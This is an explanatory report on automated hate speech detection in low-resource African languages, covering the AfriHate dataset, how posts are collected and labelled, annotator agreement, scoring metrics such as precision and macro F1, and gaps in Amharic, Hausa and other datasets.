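# Automated hate speech detection in low-resource African languages: datasets, model accuracy and gaps in content moderation

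## What does a hate speech detector do, and how is its accuracy measured?

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people because of their ethnicity, religion, gender or another part of their identity. Social media companies rely on it because their users publish far more than any staff could read. To build most of this software, people label several thousand posts and train a model on them to recognise the patterns that go with each label. Researchers have plenty of labelled posts in English but few or none in most of Africa's 2,000 or so languages.

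A hate speech detector usually takes a post and assigns it one label. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, uses the labels hate, abusive and neutral. Other researchers ask only whether a post is hateful, or allow several labels per post. According to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), yes-or-no labels are easier to scale to many languages, while finer labels capture more but require more data and annotation work.

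A typical classifier starts from a pretrained encoder, a language model such as AfroXLMR that has already processed a large body of text and can turn a post into a list of numbers. Developers add a small final layer and fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on labelled posts. The model then produces a score for each label, such as 0.7 for hate, 0.2 for abusive and 0.1 for neutral. Developers can choose the label with the highest score, or flag every post whose hate score is above a set threshold. They can also skip this training by giving a general-purpose language model the post and a set of definitions, and asking it for a label in words.

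### What happens to a flagged post

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The same wrong prediction can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on what the second system does with the post.

Automatic removal leaves the least room for error because no person checks the post first. Muhammad and colleagues rule it out for models built on their data because of the high risk of false positives. They want a native or near-native speaker involved in any system that uses such a model.

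False alarms do less harm in triage, where the model ranks posts and people review those at the top. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the post's author. Meta orders its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A hate speech classifier estimates that likelihood.

The remaining use is measurement, in which nobody acts on individual posts. Meta's *Prevalence* page explains how the company samples views of content, labels the content shown and estimates the percentage of views that were of violating material. A prevalence of 0.20% means 20 views in every 10,000. Researchers usually count posts instead of views, and the two measures can differ a lot because one post may get a million views and another none. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had begun to use AI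 to help with this measurement too.

Meta is also shifting more enforcement decisions to software. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to what Meta calls AI-first enforcement, but only where new systems consistently outperform existing ones in tests. Under the plan, people still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

### Where hate speech begins

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' working definition in *Understanding hate speech* is broad. It covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are". This can mean their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or any "other identity factor". The definition does not cover language about states, public officials, religious leaders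 or the tenets of a faith.

A platform needs rules its reviewers can apply thousands of times a day, so Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is much more specific. It covers direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The more severe of its two tiers includes slurs and comparisons with animals or insects, and the other includes insults and calls for exclusion. Such rules also change. An earlier version gave statements such as "I hate" and "I despise", aimed at a protected group, as examples of banned content, but the current version no longer lists them.

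In AfriHate, hate speech includes attacks based on political affiliation, which is not one of Meta's protected characteristics. Politics is the main target in some of the dataset's languages. Annotators marked it as a target 1,247 times in the Amharic tweets, compared with 902 times for ethnicity. In Kinyarwanda they marked it 1,096 times, in a dataset with 1,268 hateful tweets. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would flag many posts that Meta's policy does not cover.

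The mismatch is probably smaller than the raw counts suggest, because party and ethnicity overlap. One tweet in Twi, a language of Ghana, described Ewe members of the NDC party as animals. The tweet is labelled as politics, but the Ewe are an ethnic group, and Meta's more severe tier includes comparing an ethnic group to animals. Meta also treats some words as stand-ins for a protected characteristic where local usage supports that. Still, an AfriHate score doesn't measure how well a model would enforce Meta's rule.

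The definition of hate speech varies slightly even within AfriHate. Muhammad and colleagues wrote five prompts to test general-purpose language models. One names political affiliation in its definition. The other four list race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and include politics only under the phrase "or other characteristics".

Hate speech is just as hard to separate from abusive language, which some datasets call offensive language. Abusive language means insults or profanity that do not attack someone for a group identity. Swear words are a poor guide to which category a post belongs in. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. "May be he is a cheapskate" is rude but does not refer to any group. A sentence saying that people of a certain religion should not be allowed inside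 is hate speech, though it contains no rude words. The survey also notes that researchers in one study have labelled posts as hate that researchers in another labelled as abuse.

Moderators need to distinguish abuse from hate because Meta's policy counts an insult as hateful conduct only if it targets people for a protected characteristic. A model that merges the two labels would treat an insult in a quarrel about football the same way as an attack on an ethnic group. It could also appear much better at finding hate than it is. The Hausa part of AfriHate has 2,336 abusive tweets and 343 hateful ones, so abuse would make up 87% of a combined "offensive" class. A model could miss nearly every hateful tweet and still detect most of that class.

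### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digitised text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of the term, though a lack of labelled data was the most common criterion. The papers applied it to languages with few speakers as well as languages with millions.

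A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) puts the number of Swahili (Kiswahili) speakers at more than 100 million but classes the language as low-resource because developers have so little ready-made training data. The United Nations puts the number of speakers at over 200 million.

Four languages come up most often in what follows:

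- **Amharic** has most of its speakers in Ethiopia. They write it in the Ethiopic script, in which a character typically stands for a consonant and a vowel together.
- **Hausa** is a language of northern Nigeria and Niger, with speakers in Ghana and Cameroon as well. The labelled tweets are in Latin script.
- **Kinyarwanda** is the national language of Rwanda and uses the Latin script.
- **Swahili** stretches across Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and several neighbouring countries. It also uses the Latin script, and many Kenyans and Tanzanians mix it with English in the same sentence.

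These four languages are well supplied with data by African standards. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) put all four in the top group of their ranking, the 15 languages they consider ready for inclusion in AI safety benchmarks. Even this group has little text by world standards. Azime and colleagues found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a web text collection for training language models, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. In *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025) found that 20 language models together supported 42 African languages, leaving more than 98% without support. Amharic and Swahili were among only four languages that the models consistently covered. Results for these four languages are therefore likely to be better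 than results for African languages as a whole.

A language can also have a fair amount of plain text but very little labelled text. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports a collection of 1.54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa, a respectable amount for pretraining an encoder. That does little to make up for the shortage of labelled examples in AfriHate, which has only 343 hateful Hausa tweets from which a model can learn to recognise hate speech.

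### How to score a detector

To test a model, researchers hold back some of the labelled posts during training, run the trained model on them and compare its labels with the human annotators' labels. The scores measure how closely the model agrees with the annotators, under the definition of hate speech they used.

Suppose the held-back set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The model flags 120 posts, and 80 of those are hateful. That makes 80 true positives (TP), 40 false positives (FP), which are harmless posts it flagged, and 20 false negatives (FN), which are hateful posts it missed. The remaining 860 are true negatives (TN), which are harmless posts it did not flag.

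Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value, so a model with very low recall gets a low F1 even if its precision is perfect. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model labeled correctly.

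| Measure | Formula | Model that flags 120 posts | Model that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (P) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | undefined |
| Recall (R) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 for hate | 2 × P × R / (P + R) | 0.73 | 0 (by convention) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 94% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | sum of class F1 scores / number of classes | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Weighted F1 | sum of (class share × class F1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

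The last column shows why accuracy can be misleading. A model that flags nothing detects no hate speech, but it is still 90% accurate because 90% of the posts are harmless.

Macro and weighted F1 combine the F1 scores for every class, including the harmless one. The working model scores 0.73 on the hateful class and 0.97 on the harmless class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, so the hateful class counts as much as the harmless one despite being a ninth of its size. Weighted F1 multiplies each score by the class's share of the posts, here 0.1 and 0.9, so the harmless class dominates the result. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes weighted F1 as behaving similarly to accuracy and questions why anyone would prefer it. In the table, the model that flags nothing has a weighted F1 of 0.85, the same number as the macro F1 of the model that catches four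 in five hateful posts, so a weighted score from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a macro score from another.

Macro F1, which Muhammad and colleagues use as their main measure, can hide poor performance on hate speech because it averages the F1 scores for all classes. A detector that scores 0.85 for abusive, 0.85 for neutral and only 0.30 for hate still has a macro F1 of 0.67. The F1 score for the hate class alone is more informative, where researchers publish it.

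*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) describes two different formulas that researchers call macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The results are usually close, but they can differ widely. If a model flags only one post out of the 1,000, correctly, and misses the other 99 hateful ones, the first formula gives 0.48 and the second gives 0.66. The paper recommends the first.

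Which measure matters most depends on what the model is for. Precision matters most if every flagged post is removed automatically, because the example model would delete 40 harmless posts along with 80 hateful ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, across all its policies and all countries. These figures reflect only wrongful enforcement, not how much violating content stayed up, and precision for Hausa could be much lower than the worldwide average.

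When the goal is to measure how common hate speech is, individual errors matter less because false alarms and missed posts partly cancel out. The example model would flag 12% of posts as hateful, when 10% actually are. Multiplying the flagged share by the model's precision and dividing by its recall corrects the estimate, provided that both figures hold for the new posts.

Average precision measures how well a detector ranks posts, which suits triage because reviewers work down a list and there may be no fixed threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at each hateful post, counting that post and all those ranked above it. As a formula, it is the sum of (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ, where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall for the top k posts. If a list of five has hateful posts in first and third place, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is 0.83. A perfect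 ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a long list scores roughly the share of hateful posts in it, which is 0.10 in the 1,000-post example. An average precision of 0.30 would therefore be poor in a set where a quarter of the posts are hateful but impressive where one in a thousand is. Plain precision also drops when hate gets rarer, even if the model has not changed.

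## How are hate speech datasets for African languages made?

A random sample of posts contains very little hate speech, so researchers who need hundreds of examples have to search for them. Where they search affects which kinds of hate a model learns to recognise, and the people who label the posts decide what counts as hate. The test posts are collected and labelled in the same way, so flaws in the process affect the test scores as well as the model.

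### Finding the posts

Muhammad and colleagues built AfriHate from tweets from 2012 to 2023, which they downloaded through Twitter's Academic API before the company suspended free academic access. The API gave them up to 10 million tweets a month. Twitter's language support covered only two of AfriHate's 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keyword, hashtag, location, user account and common function words.

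Native speakers drew up the first keyword lists. Social media influencers then asked their followers to add hateful or abusive words through an anonymous form, which brought in people from more varied backgrounds. The team also took terms from two existing lists, by PeaceTech Lab and Hatebase, and had native speakers edit them. The final lists range from 36 keywords for Swahili to 626 for Kinyarwanda.

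Searching by keyword causes selection bias. The dataset will usually miss a post that attacks a group without using a listed word. The listed words also recur in hateful posts, so a model can learn to react to the word rather than the attack. Muhammad and colleagues tried to limit this by using long lists and adding controversial local topics, but they consider some selection bias unavoidable.

Even with keywords, the team found too little hate in some languages. In Hausa, for example, many of the keywords are harmless in parts of Nigeria, and most of the tweets in a trial run were neutral. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked out all the tweets by hand, using keywords and a list of public figures who often post hateful or abusive content. This finds hate efficiently but limits the dataset to a narrow set of people and subjects. That limit may help explain why most of the hateful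 Kinyarwanda tweets are about politics. A model could also pick up these people's habits and do worse on posts by ordinary users.

The team also reused older datasets. For Nigerian Pidgin, they used part of an earlier hate speech dataset in which a model had chosen some of the tweets for people to label. They had annotators recheck the tweets labelled hateful or offensive, but not those labelled neutral. This could correct tweets wrongly labelled hateful or offensive, but not hateful tweets that the first annotators had labelled neutral.

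One Swahili dataset includes relabelled tweets from a hate speech dataset, a misinformation dataset and the negative part of AfriSenti, a collection of tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral in tone. AfriSenti may be a poor source of hate speech because its compilers seem to have deleted offensive content while collecting it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), who audited datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, note that the compilers of a sentiment dataset did this, and AfriSenti is the only sentiment dataset in their audit.

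Onuoha and colleagues found that several Swahili datasets consist of the same pool of tweets, labelled again each time. One has 101,014 labelled items, but they come from three datasets already in the audit. This reuse creates another problem when researchers train a model on one of these datasets and test it on another, because the model may have been trained on some of the test tweets.

Muhammad and colleagues then removed retweets, duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words, and replaced usernames with a placeholder. They also had to identify each tweet's language, because people in one place may speak several languages and a keyword can exist in more than one. Existing language identification tools did badly on African social media posts, which often mix languages or use more than one script, so the team built their own by training AfroXLMR further on text in 511 languages and fine-tuning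 it on labelled tweets. Annotators flagged any remaining tweets in the wrong language, and the team removed them.

### Labelling the posts

In a trial run on randomly chosen tweets from the collection, annotators found far too few examples of some classes. For eight of the 15 languages, the team added a step called pre-annotation, in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a separate pool. Several annotators then labelled the selected tweets.

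Researchers working on English often hire annotators through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These platforms have hardly any annotators for African languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers and put one native speaker in charge of quality for each language. The annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral and marked the target of any hate.

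Each tweet received three or four labels, and a label became final if two of three or three of four annotators agreed on it. In the languages with pre-annotation, three annotators labelled each tweet and the pre-annotation label counted as a fourth vote. A tweet could therefore have one vote for hate or abuse before the other annotators saw it.

Few people cast these votes. Eleven people worked on Amharic, but seven of the languages had only three annotators each. In those seven languages, a model's test score measures how closely its labels match the judgments of the same three people who labelled its training data. Another three speakers of the language might label the same text differently.

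### Measuring agreement

Researchers check how consistent the labels are by measuring inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of pairs of annotators who gave a tweet the same label, averaged over all tweets. If two of three annotators label a tweet hate and the third labels it neutral, one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement for that tweet is 1/3.

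Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and kappa statistics correct for that. Muhammad and colleagues use free-marginal kappa, which assumes that an annotator who guessed would choose every label equally often. With k labels, two guessers would agree 1/k of the time:

κ = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. AfriHate has three labels, so chance agreement is 1/3. If Pₒ is 0.75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.63, the value for Amharic.

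The scores range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. The observed agreement in this table was calculated from the scores by rearranging the formula.

| Language | Free-marginal kappa | Observed agreement | Annotators in total | Pre-annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 0.46 | 64% | 7 | No |
| Tigrinya | 0.46 | 64% | 8 | No |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 70% | 5 | No |
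| Xhosa | 0.62 | 75% | 3 | Yes |
| Amharic | 0.63 | 75% | 11 | No |
| Yorùbá | 0.68 | 79% | 4 | No |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 83% | 3 | Yes |
| Twi | 0.75 | 83% | 3 | Yes |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.81 | 87% | 3 | Yes |
| Zulu | 0.81 | 87% | 3 | Yes |

Muhammad and colleagues suggest that pre-selection raised agreement in several languages, either through pre-annotation or because native speakers had collected only tweets that looked abusive. A high kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were more careful or the guidelines clearer. People who skim a pool of posts for hate tend to pick the obvious cases and leave out the borderline ones that annotators argue about. The test set then has fewer borderline posts too, so a model may score higher on it than on a more typical mix.

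The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Average kappa is about 0.73 in the eight languages with pre-annotation and 0.58 in the other seven. However, seven of those eight languages had only three annotators, while each of the others had at least four. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues found in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) that agreement tends to fall as the number of annotators rises. Either pre-annotation or having fewer annotators could explain the gap, and Xhosa had both but still scored only 0.62.

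The choice of kappa also makes a big difference for the Twi data, where 84% of the tweets are abusive. Cohen's kappa, the more common version, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. Two annotators who each chose "abusive" 84% of the time would agree on about 70% of tweets even if they assigned the labels at random, so matching labels are weak evidence that they share a definition. Belay and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for Twi, compared with a free-marginal kappa of 0.75.

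Low agreement also occurs outside African languages. *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, has moderate agreement, and its paper cites scores of 0.34 to 0.46 for English hate speech on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement can also be much lower than in AfriHate. Onuoha and colleagues list a kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan part of the XTREMESPEECH dataset, which local fact-checkers labelled. The fact-checkers had to distinguish derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, which may be harder than separating hate from neutral posts.

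### Two other approaches in Amharic

Researchers have labelled Amharic tweets in several ways, so their methods can be compared within one language. For *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches*, Ayele, Yimam and colleagues (2023) drew on more than 18 million tweets they had collected since 2014. They took 3.8 million from October 2020 to November 2021, a period that included a national election and the war in Tigray. Removing retweets and tweets in other languages left 902,000, and keeping only those with a hateful or offensive keyword left 153,000. After they removed near-copies and tweets no longer on Twitter, they had about 113,000.

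Ayele and colleagues' first 3,013 labelled tweets all contained keywords, and about half were hateful. The researchers decided that this was too unbalanced, so for the main round they drew 70% of each batch from tweets with keywords and 30% from tweets without any. The second group gives a model some examples of language without the listed words, though the mix is still far from a random sample. The dataset also comes from 14 months of political crisis, so its topics and insults may not match those of calmer years.

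The first round also included tweets that were no longer on Twitter, and these were about as likely to be hateful as the tweets that were still up. Leaving them out of the final dataset therefore probably didn't remove an especially hateful group, at least among tweets with keywords.

Two native speakers labelled each of the 15,100 tweets independently, and a third person, the curator, chose the final label. Unlike in a majority vote, the curator could overrule both annotators. In one case, both marked a tweet offensive, perhaps because they thought it was aimed at the user it mentioned, but the curator thought its author was only explaining what a word meant and marked it normal. A good curator can catch mistakes like this, but one person's judgement settles every disputed case.

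Ayele and colleagues' annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 in the first round and 0.48 in the main one. Belay and colleagues calculated a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 for AfriHate's Amharic tweets. The gap is smaller than a comparison with AfriHate's 0.63 for Amharic would imply, because that figure is a free-marginal kappa. Ayele and colleagues also gave annotators a fourth option, "unsure".

Crowdsourcing worked less well. *Hate Speech Detection and Analysis for Low-Resource Languages* (Ayele, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes an attempt to label Amharic tweets on Toloka, an online platform where people do small tasks for pay. In two trials of 200 tweets each, agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was 0.15 and 0.25. The main round covered 5,000 tweets about violent or divisive events in Ethiopia. It attracted 579 workers from 27 countries, and the researchers banned 154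 of them from the project. Agreement for the whole dataset was 0.34.

Some workers seem not to have known Amharic. The researchers had planted tweets with known labels among the tasks, and workers' answers to these suggested that some were using Google Translate. When the researchers limited the work to people living in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, nobody started a task for about two days. When they reopened it to anyone registered as an Amharic speaker, workers finished it within an hour and a half.

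Of the 5,400 tweets, 801 had three different labels from three workers. The researchers asked for a fourth label on these, but 134 then had one vote for each of the four options. One of the 134 was a plain news item about a politician's election as party chair.

Workers also sometimes agreed on the wrong label. All three labelled one tweet as hate even though it called for an end to genocide against the Amhara, an Ethiopian ethnic group. They also all chose "normal" for a tweet that Ayele considers clear abuse of an ethnic group. Both cases count as perfect agreement when kappa is calculated.

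Pay was low in both projects. Toloka workers received $0.10 for 15 tweets, or about $1.16 an hour at the average speed in one batch. Ayele suggests the low rate may have reduced the quality of the work. However, annotators in the 2023 study earned only a little more, about $1.50 an hour, which was close to the hourly wage of an Ethiopian with a bachelor's degree. Training and knowledge of Amharic probably explain more of the difference in quality than pay.

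Muhammad and colleagues paid their annotators more than the minimum wage. Because reading abuse for hours can be distressing, annotators could contact the team for help and stop at any time. Some researchers limit how much abuse each person reads, but this can leave too few repeat labels to measure agreement. Onuoha and colleagues consider this defensible, but point out that the labels for the language with the fewest resources are often checked the least as a result.

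### What happens to disagreement

According to Belay and colleagues, all the annotators agreed on only 36% of the Somali tweets in AfriHate. For the other tweets, the final label depends on the rule for combining the annotators' votes, and it doesn't show that they disagreed.

When annotators split evenly between two labels, a majority vote can't settle the tie. Belay and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AfriHate, report that this happened in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá, and that the hate label took priority. A tweet in these languages can therefore count as hate even when half of its annotators thought it wasn't. In a language with three annotators per tweet, two have to choose hate. Giving hate priority probably keeps some real hate speech that a stricter rule would miss, but it also adds doubtful examples and makes the amount of hate speech harder to compare across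 languages.

Belay and colleagues tested an alternative to training on a single combined label. They compared every pair of annotators on the tweets both had labelled, then sorted the annotators into groups, usually three, whose members tended to agree. In languages where the same three people labelled every tweet, each person formed a group of one. Each group's majority label became a separate label for the tweet. In the multi-label version of the method, a single model learns to predict all the groups' labels, and a vote among its predictions gives the final answer.

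Averaged across hate speech datasets in 12 African languages and English, macro F1 was 0.61 for models trained on the majority vote and 0.74 for both the multi-label version and a similar one called multitask. That is a large improvement, but the majority-vote models were weak. Belay and colleagues trained all their models for only three passes through the data, while Muhammad and colleagues had earlier trained the same pretrained encoder for 20. In Zulu, the majority-vote model scored 0.21 in Belay and colleagues' study and 0.81 in Muhammad and colleagues' study.

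The table gives macro F1 for the five African languages in which Belay and colleagues grouped annotators. The two studies used different test sets, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Language | Majority vote, Belay and colleagues | Grouped annotators (multi-label), Belay and colleagues | Majority vote, Muhammad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
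| Igbo | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Oromo | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Somali | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Tigrinya | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Compared with the better-trained models, grouping still seems to help in Somali and Oromo, but it helps only slightly in Tigrinya and not at all in Amharic or Igbo. The gain is largest in Somali, which is also one of the two languages with the lowest agreement. This would be expected if combining labels into one discards useful information, though five languages are too few to be sure.

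Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label, so their results measure only how well grouping predicts the majority's view. Other researchers could test whether it also preserves the minority's view, because Muhammad and colleagues have published the individual annotators' labels.

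## Which datasets exist, and what do they leave out?

AfriHate covers more African languages than any other hate speech dataset, with 90,437 tweets in 15 languages. Most of the others cover one to three languages, and some are merged or relabelled versions of older datasets.

The class counts that Muhammad and colleagues published for AfriHate add up to 16,666 hateful tweets. More than two-thirds of these are in Swahili, Tigrinya, Oromo or Amharic, and six of the languages in the table have fewer than 400 each. The table leaves out Moroccan and Algerian Arabic, whose published counts are contradictory.

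| Language | Tweets | Hate | Abusive | Neutral | Most common target of hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 21,092 | 3,974 | 7,708 | 9,410 | Ethnicity (2,799) |
| Tigrinya | 5,072 | 2,940 | 1,070 | 1,062 | Politics (2,251) |
| Oromo | 5,032 | 2,293 | 667 | 2,072 | Politics (1,550) |
| Amharic | 4,958 | 2,246 | 1,353 | 1,359 | Politics (1,247) |
| Kinyarwanda | 4,722 | 1,268 | 1,146 | 2,308 | Politics (1,096) |
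| Nigerian Pidgin | 10,599 | 1,177 | 5,238 | 4,184 | Ethnicity (537) |
| Twi | 3,901 | 443 | 3,278 | 180 | Ethnicity (245) |
| Somali | 4,660 | 388 | 1,404 | 2,868 | Politics (703) |
| Hausa | 6,644 | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | Religion (38) |
| Igbo | 5,003 | 251 | 3,510 | 1,242 | Ethnicity (383) |
| Xhosa | 3,683 | 210 | 1,550 | 1,923 | Gender (111) |
| Yorùbá | 4,879 | 150 | 2,655 | 2,074 | Ethnicity (103) |
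| Zulu | 4,308 | 147 | 1,839 | 2,322 | Ethnicity (241) |

Hate makes up 45% of the Amharic tweets in the dataset and 5% of the Hausa ones, but much of that gap could come from the search terms used to collect the tweets rather than from how much hate speakers of each language post. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it brings in many harmless tweets.

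The smallest classes also leave little to train on. Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 tweets of each class in every test set, which makes the scores more stable. The Zulu dataset has only 147 hateful tweets, so at most 47 are left for training and tuning a model.

### Whom the hateful tweets attack

The targets of hate speech labelled in the datasets differ sharply between languages. In Kinyarwanda, 89% of the target labels are for politics and 8% for ethnicity, while in Swahili 68% are for ethnicity and 6% for politics. A model trained on the Kinyarwanda tweets would have fewer than 100 examples of ethnic hate to learn from, even though ethnic hatred led to genocide in Rwanda in 1994. The Kinyarwanda collection's focus on public figures probably explains some of the difference.

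The target counts don't match the number of hateful tweets. Amharic has 2,493 target labels for 2,246 hateful tweets, and Swahili has 4,098 for 3,974. Annotators could choose more than one target per tweet, which might explain a small excess but not the Somali figures, where politics alone has 703 labels for 388 hateful tweets. The target counts may include each annotator's choices separately, or include tweets that only a minority of annotators considered hateful.

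Hausa has only 72 target labels for 343 hateful tweets, so at least 271 tweets have no recorded target. Readers can't tell from the counts whether Hausa hate speech is mostly about religion, ethnicity or something else. Kinyarwanda is only slightly short, with 1,230 labels for 1,268 tweets.

The sizes of the Moroccan and Algerian Arabic datasets are uncertain. The published table of class counts lists 1,250 tweets for Moroccan Arabic and 4,634 for Algerian Arabic, but the table of training, development and test sets has these totals reversed. The preprint has the same contradiction. The Oromo and Igbo totals also differ between the two tables, though only by 7 and 11 tweets. Researchers who need exact figures can count the rows in the released files.

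Those files may also lack some of the data described in the paper. *ALTO* intended to use AfriHate's Swahili tweets about gender, but found that the released data had no target labels for Swahili.

### Amharic

Researchers began collecting hate speech earlier in Amharic than in most other African languages, and they started with Facebook. *A Multilingual Dataset for Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection* (Aliyu, Wajiga and Murtala, 2024) describes an early set of 4,882 Facebook comments labeled hate or no hate. A 2020 set by Tesfaye and Kakeba has 30,000 Facebook texts. *Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Hate Speech in African Languages* (Gufu, Mbogho and Ombui, 2025) describes a set of 5,000 Amharic posts with separate labels for racial, religious and gender-based hate.

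A group at the University of Hamburg in Germany and Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia has since released four Amharic datasets. Two are the crowdsourced tweets from 2022 and the 15,100 tweets from 2023, whose labelling the previous section described. The other two, both from 2024, are a set of memes and a set of tweets rated by how hateful or offensive they are.

In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024) present a dataset of 8,258 Amharic tweets, of which 4,149 are hateful, 2,164 offensive and 1,945 normal. They collected 3.9 million tweets over about 15 months from January 2022, then used lists of hateful and offensive words and the dates of controversial events to select tweets for labelling. Five native speakers labelled each tweet as hate, offensive, normal or indeterminate. They also identified the targets of any hate and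 rated the intensity of hateful and offensive tweets from 1 to 5.

A rating could help moderators decide what to review first, because a mild stereotype and a call for violence would otherwise have the same label. Ayele and colleagues used average ratings to sort the hateful tweets into three stages: "early warning" (72%), "dehumanization" (17%) and "violence and incitement" (11%). They concluded that most hate speech in the dataset was mild.

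That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the averages reflect both how intense annotators found a tweet and how many of them considered it hateful. Some tweets with a final label of hate average 0.4, although the lowest rating an annotator could give a hateful tweet was 1, so annotators who didn't consider a tweet hateful must count as zeros. If two annotators give a tweet the maximum of 5 and three don't consider it hateful, its average is 2.0, and it counts as an early warning even though two people thought it was extreme. Tweets that all five annotators considered hateful averaged 3.56, compared with 2.48 for all tweets with a final label of hate.

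The dataset also shows how often politics and ethnicity overlap in Ethiopia. The final target was politics for 3,249 tweets and ethnicity for 2,357, but the annotators between them chose both targets for 3,290 tweets. Ayele and colleagues attribute this to Ethiopia's party system, in which most parties have an ethnic base. Only 42 tweets had gender as their final target.

A meme's hateful meaning may depend on its picture and caption together, and a text classifier can't process the caption until another program has extracted it from the image. Some researchers have worked on text extracted from Amharic memes, and Debele and Woldeyohannis have combined audio of speech with its words.

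The largest Amharic resource is a compilation of about 52,000 items. Tonja, Azime and colleagues (2024) put it together in *EthioLLM*, which presents language models and benchmarks for Ethiopian languages. Roughly 30,000 items come from Tesfaye and Kakeba's Facebook data, 15,000 from the 2023 tweets and 5,300 from the crowdsourced tweets of 2022.

The larger compilation combines datasets that use different labels. The Facebook data separates hate from everything else, while the tweets also have a label for offensive language, so a post that insults one person may be labeled differently depending on its source. The compilation also includes the crowdsourced labels, on which workers often disagreed. Anyone who trains a model on the compilation and tests it on the 2023 tweets would need to remove the tweets that appear in both.

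### Hausa and other languages of Nigeria

*HausaHate* (Vargas and Guimarães, 2024) presents Hausa comments that experts labelled first as offensive or not, then, if offensive, by target: race, gender or none. It has no label for religion, the most common target among the few Hausa tweets in AfriHate with a recorded target.

Aliyu and colleagues cover the three largest Nigerian languages, with 4,467 tweets in Hausa, 4,042 in Yorùbá and 3,856 in Igbo. Members of the public suggested keywords, three linguists checked them, and the team used them to download 5,000 tweets per language. Three native speakers per language then labelled each tweet as offensive, hate or neither. Before starting, they had to reach 60% agreement on a trial batch of 100 tweets. If they fell short, they received more training and another batch.

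One of the hate keywords was "Boko Haram", the name of an armed group in northern Nigeria. People use it in news reports, expressions of sympathy and insults, which may partly explain why Aliyu and colleagues found very few hateful tweets. They announced plans to publish the data. Saminu Aliyu also worked on AfriHate, and both teams searched Twitter by keyword through its Academic API, so researchers who combine the two datasets should check for duplicates.

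In 2023, Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse published a study of offensive and threatening content in Hausa. Labels for threats don't replace labels for hate speech, because hate speech often contains no threat and a threat against one person may not be hate speech. Threat labels could still help moderators find the posts that need the fastest response.

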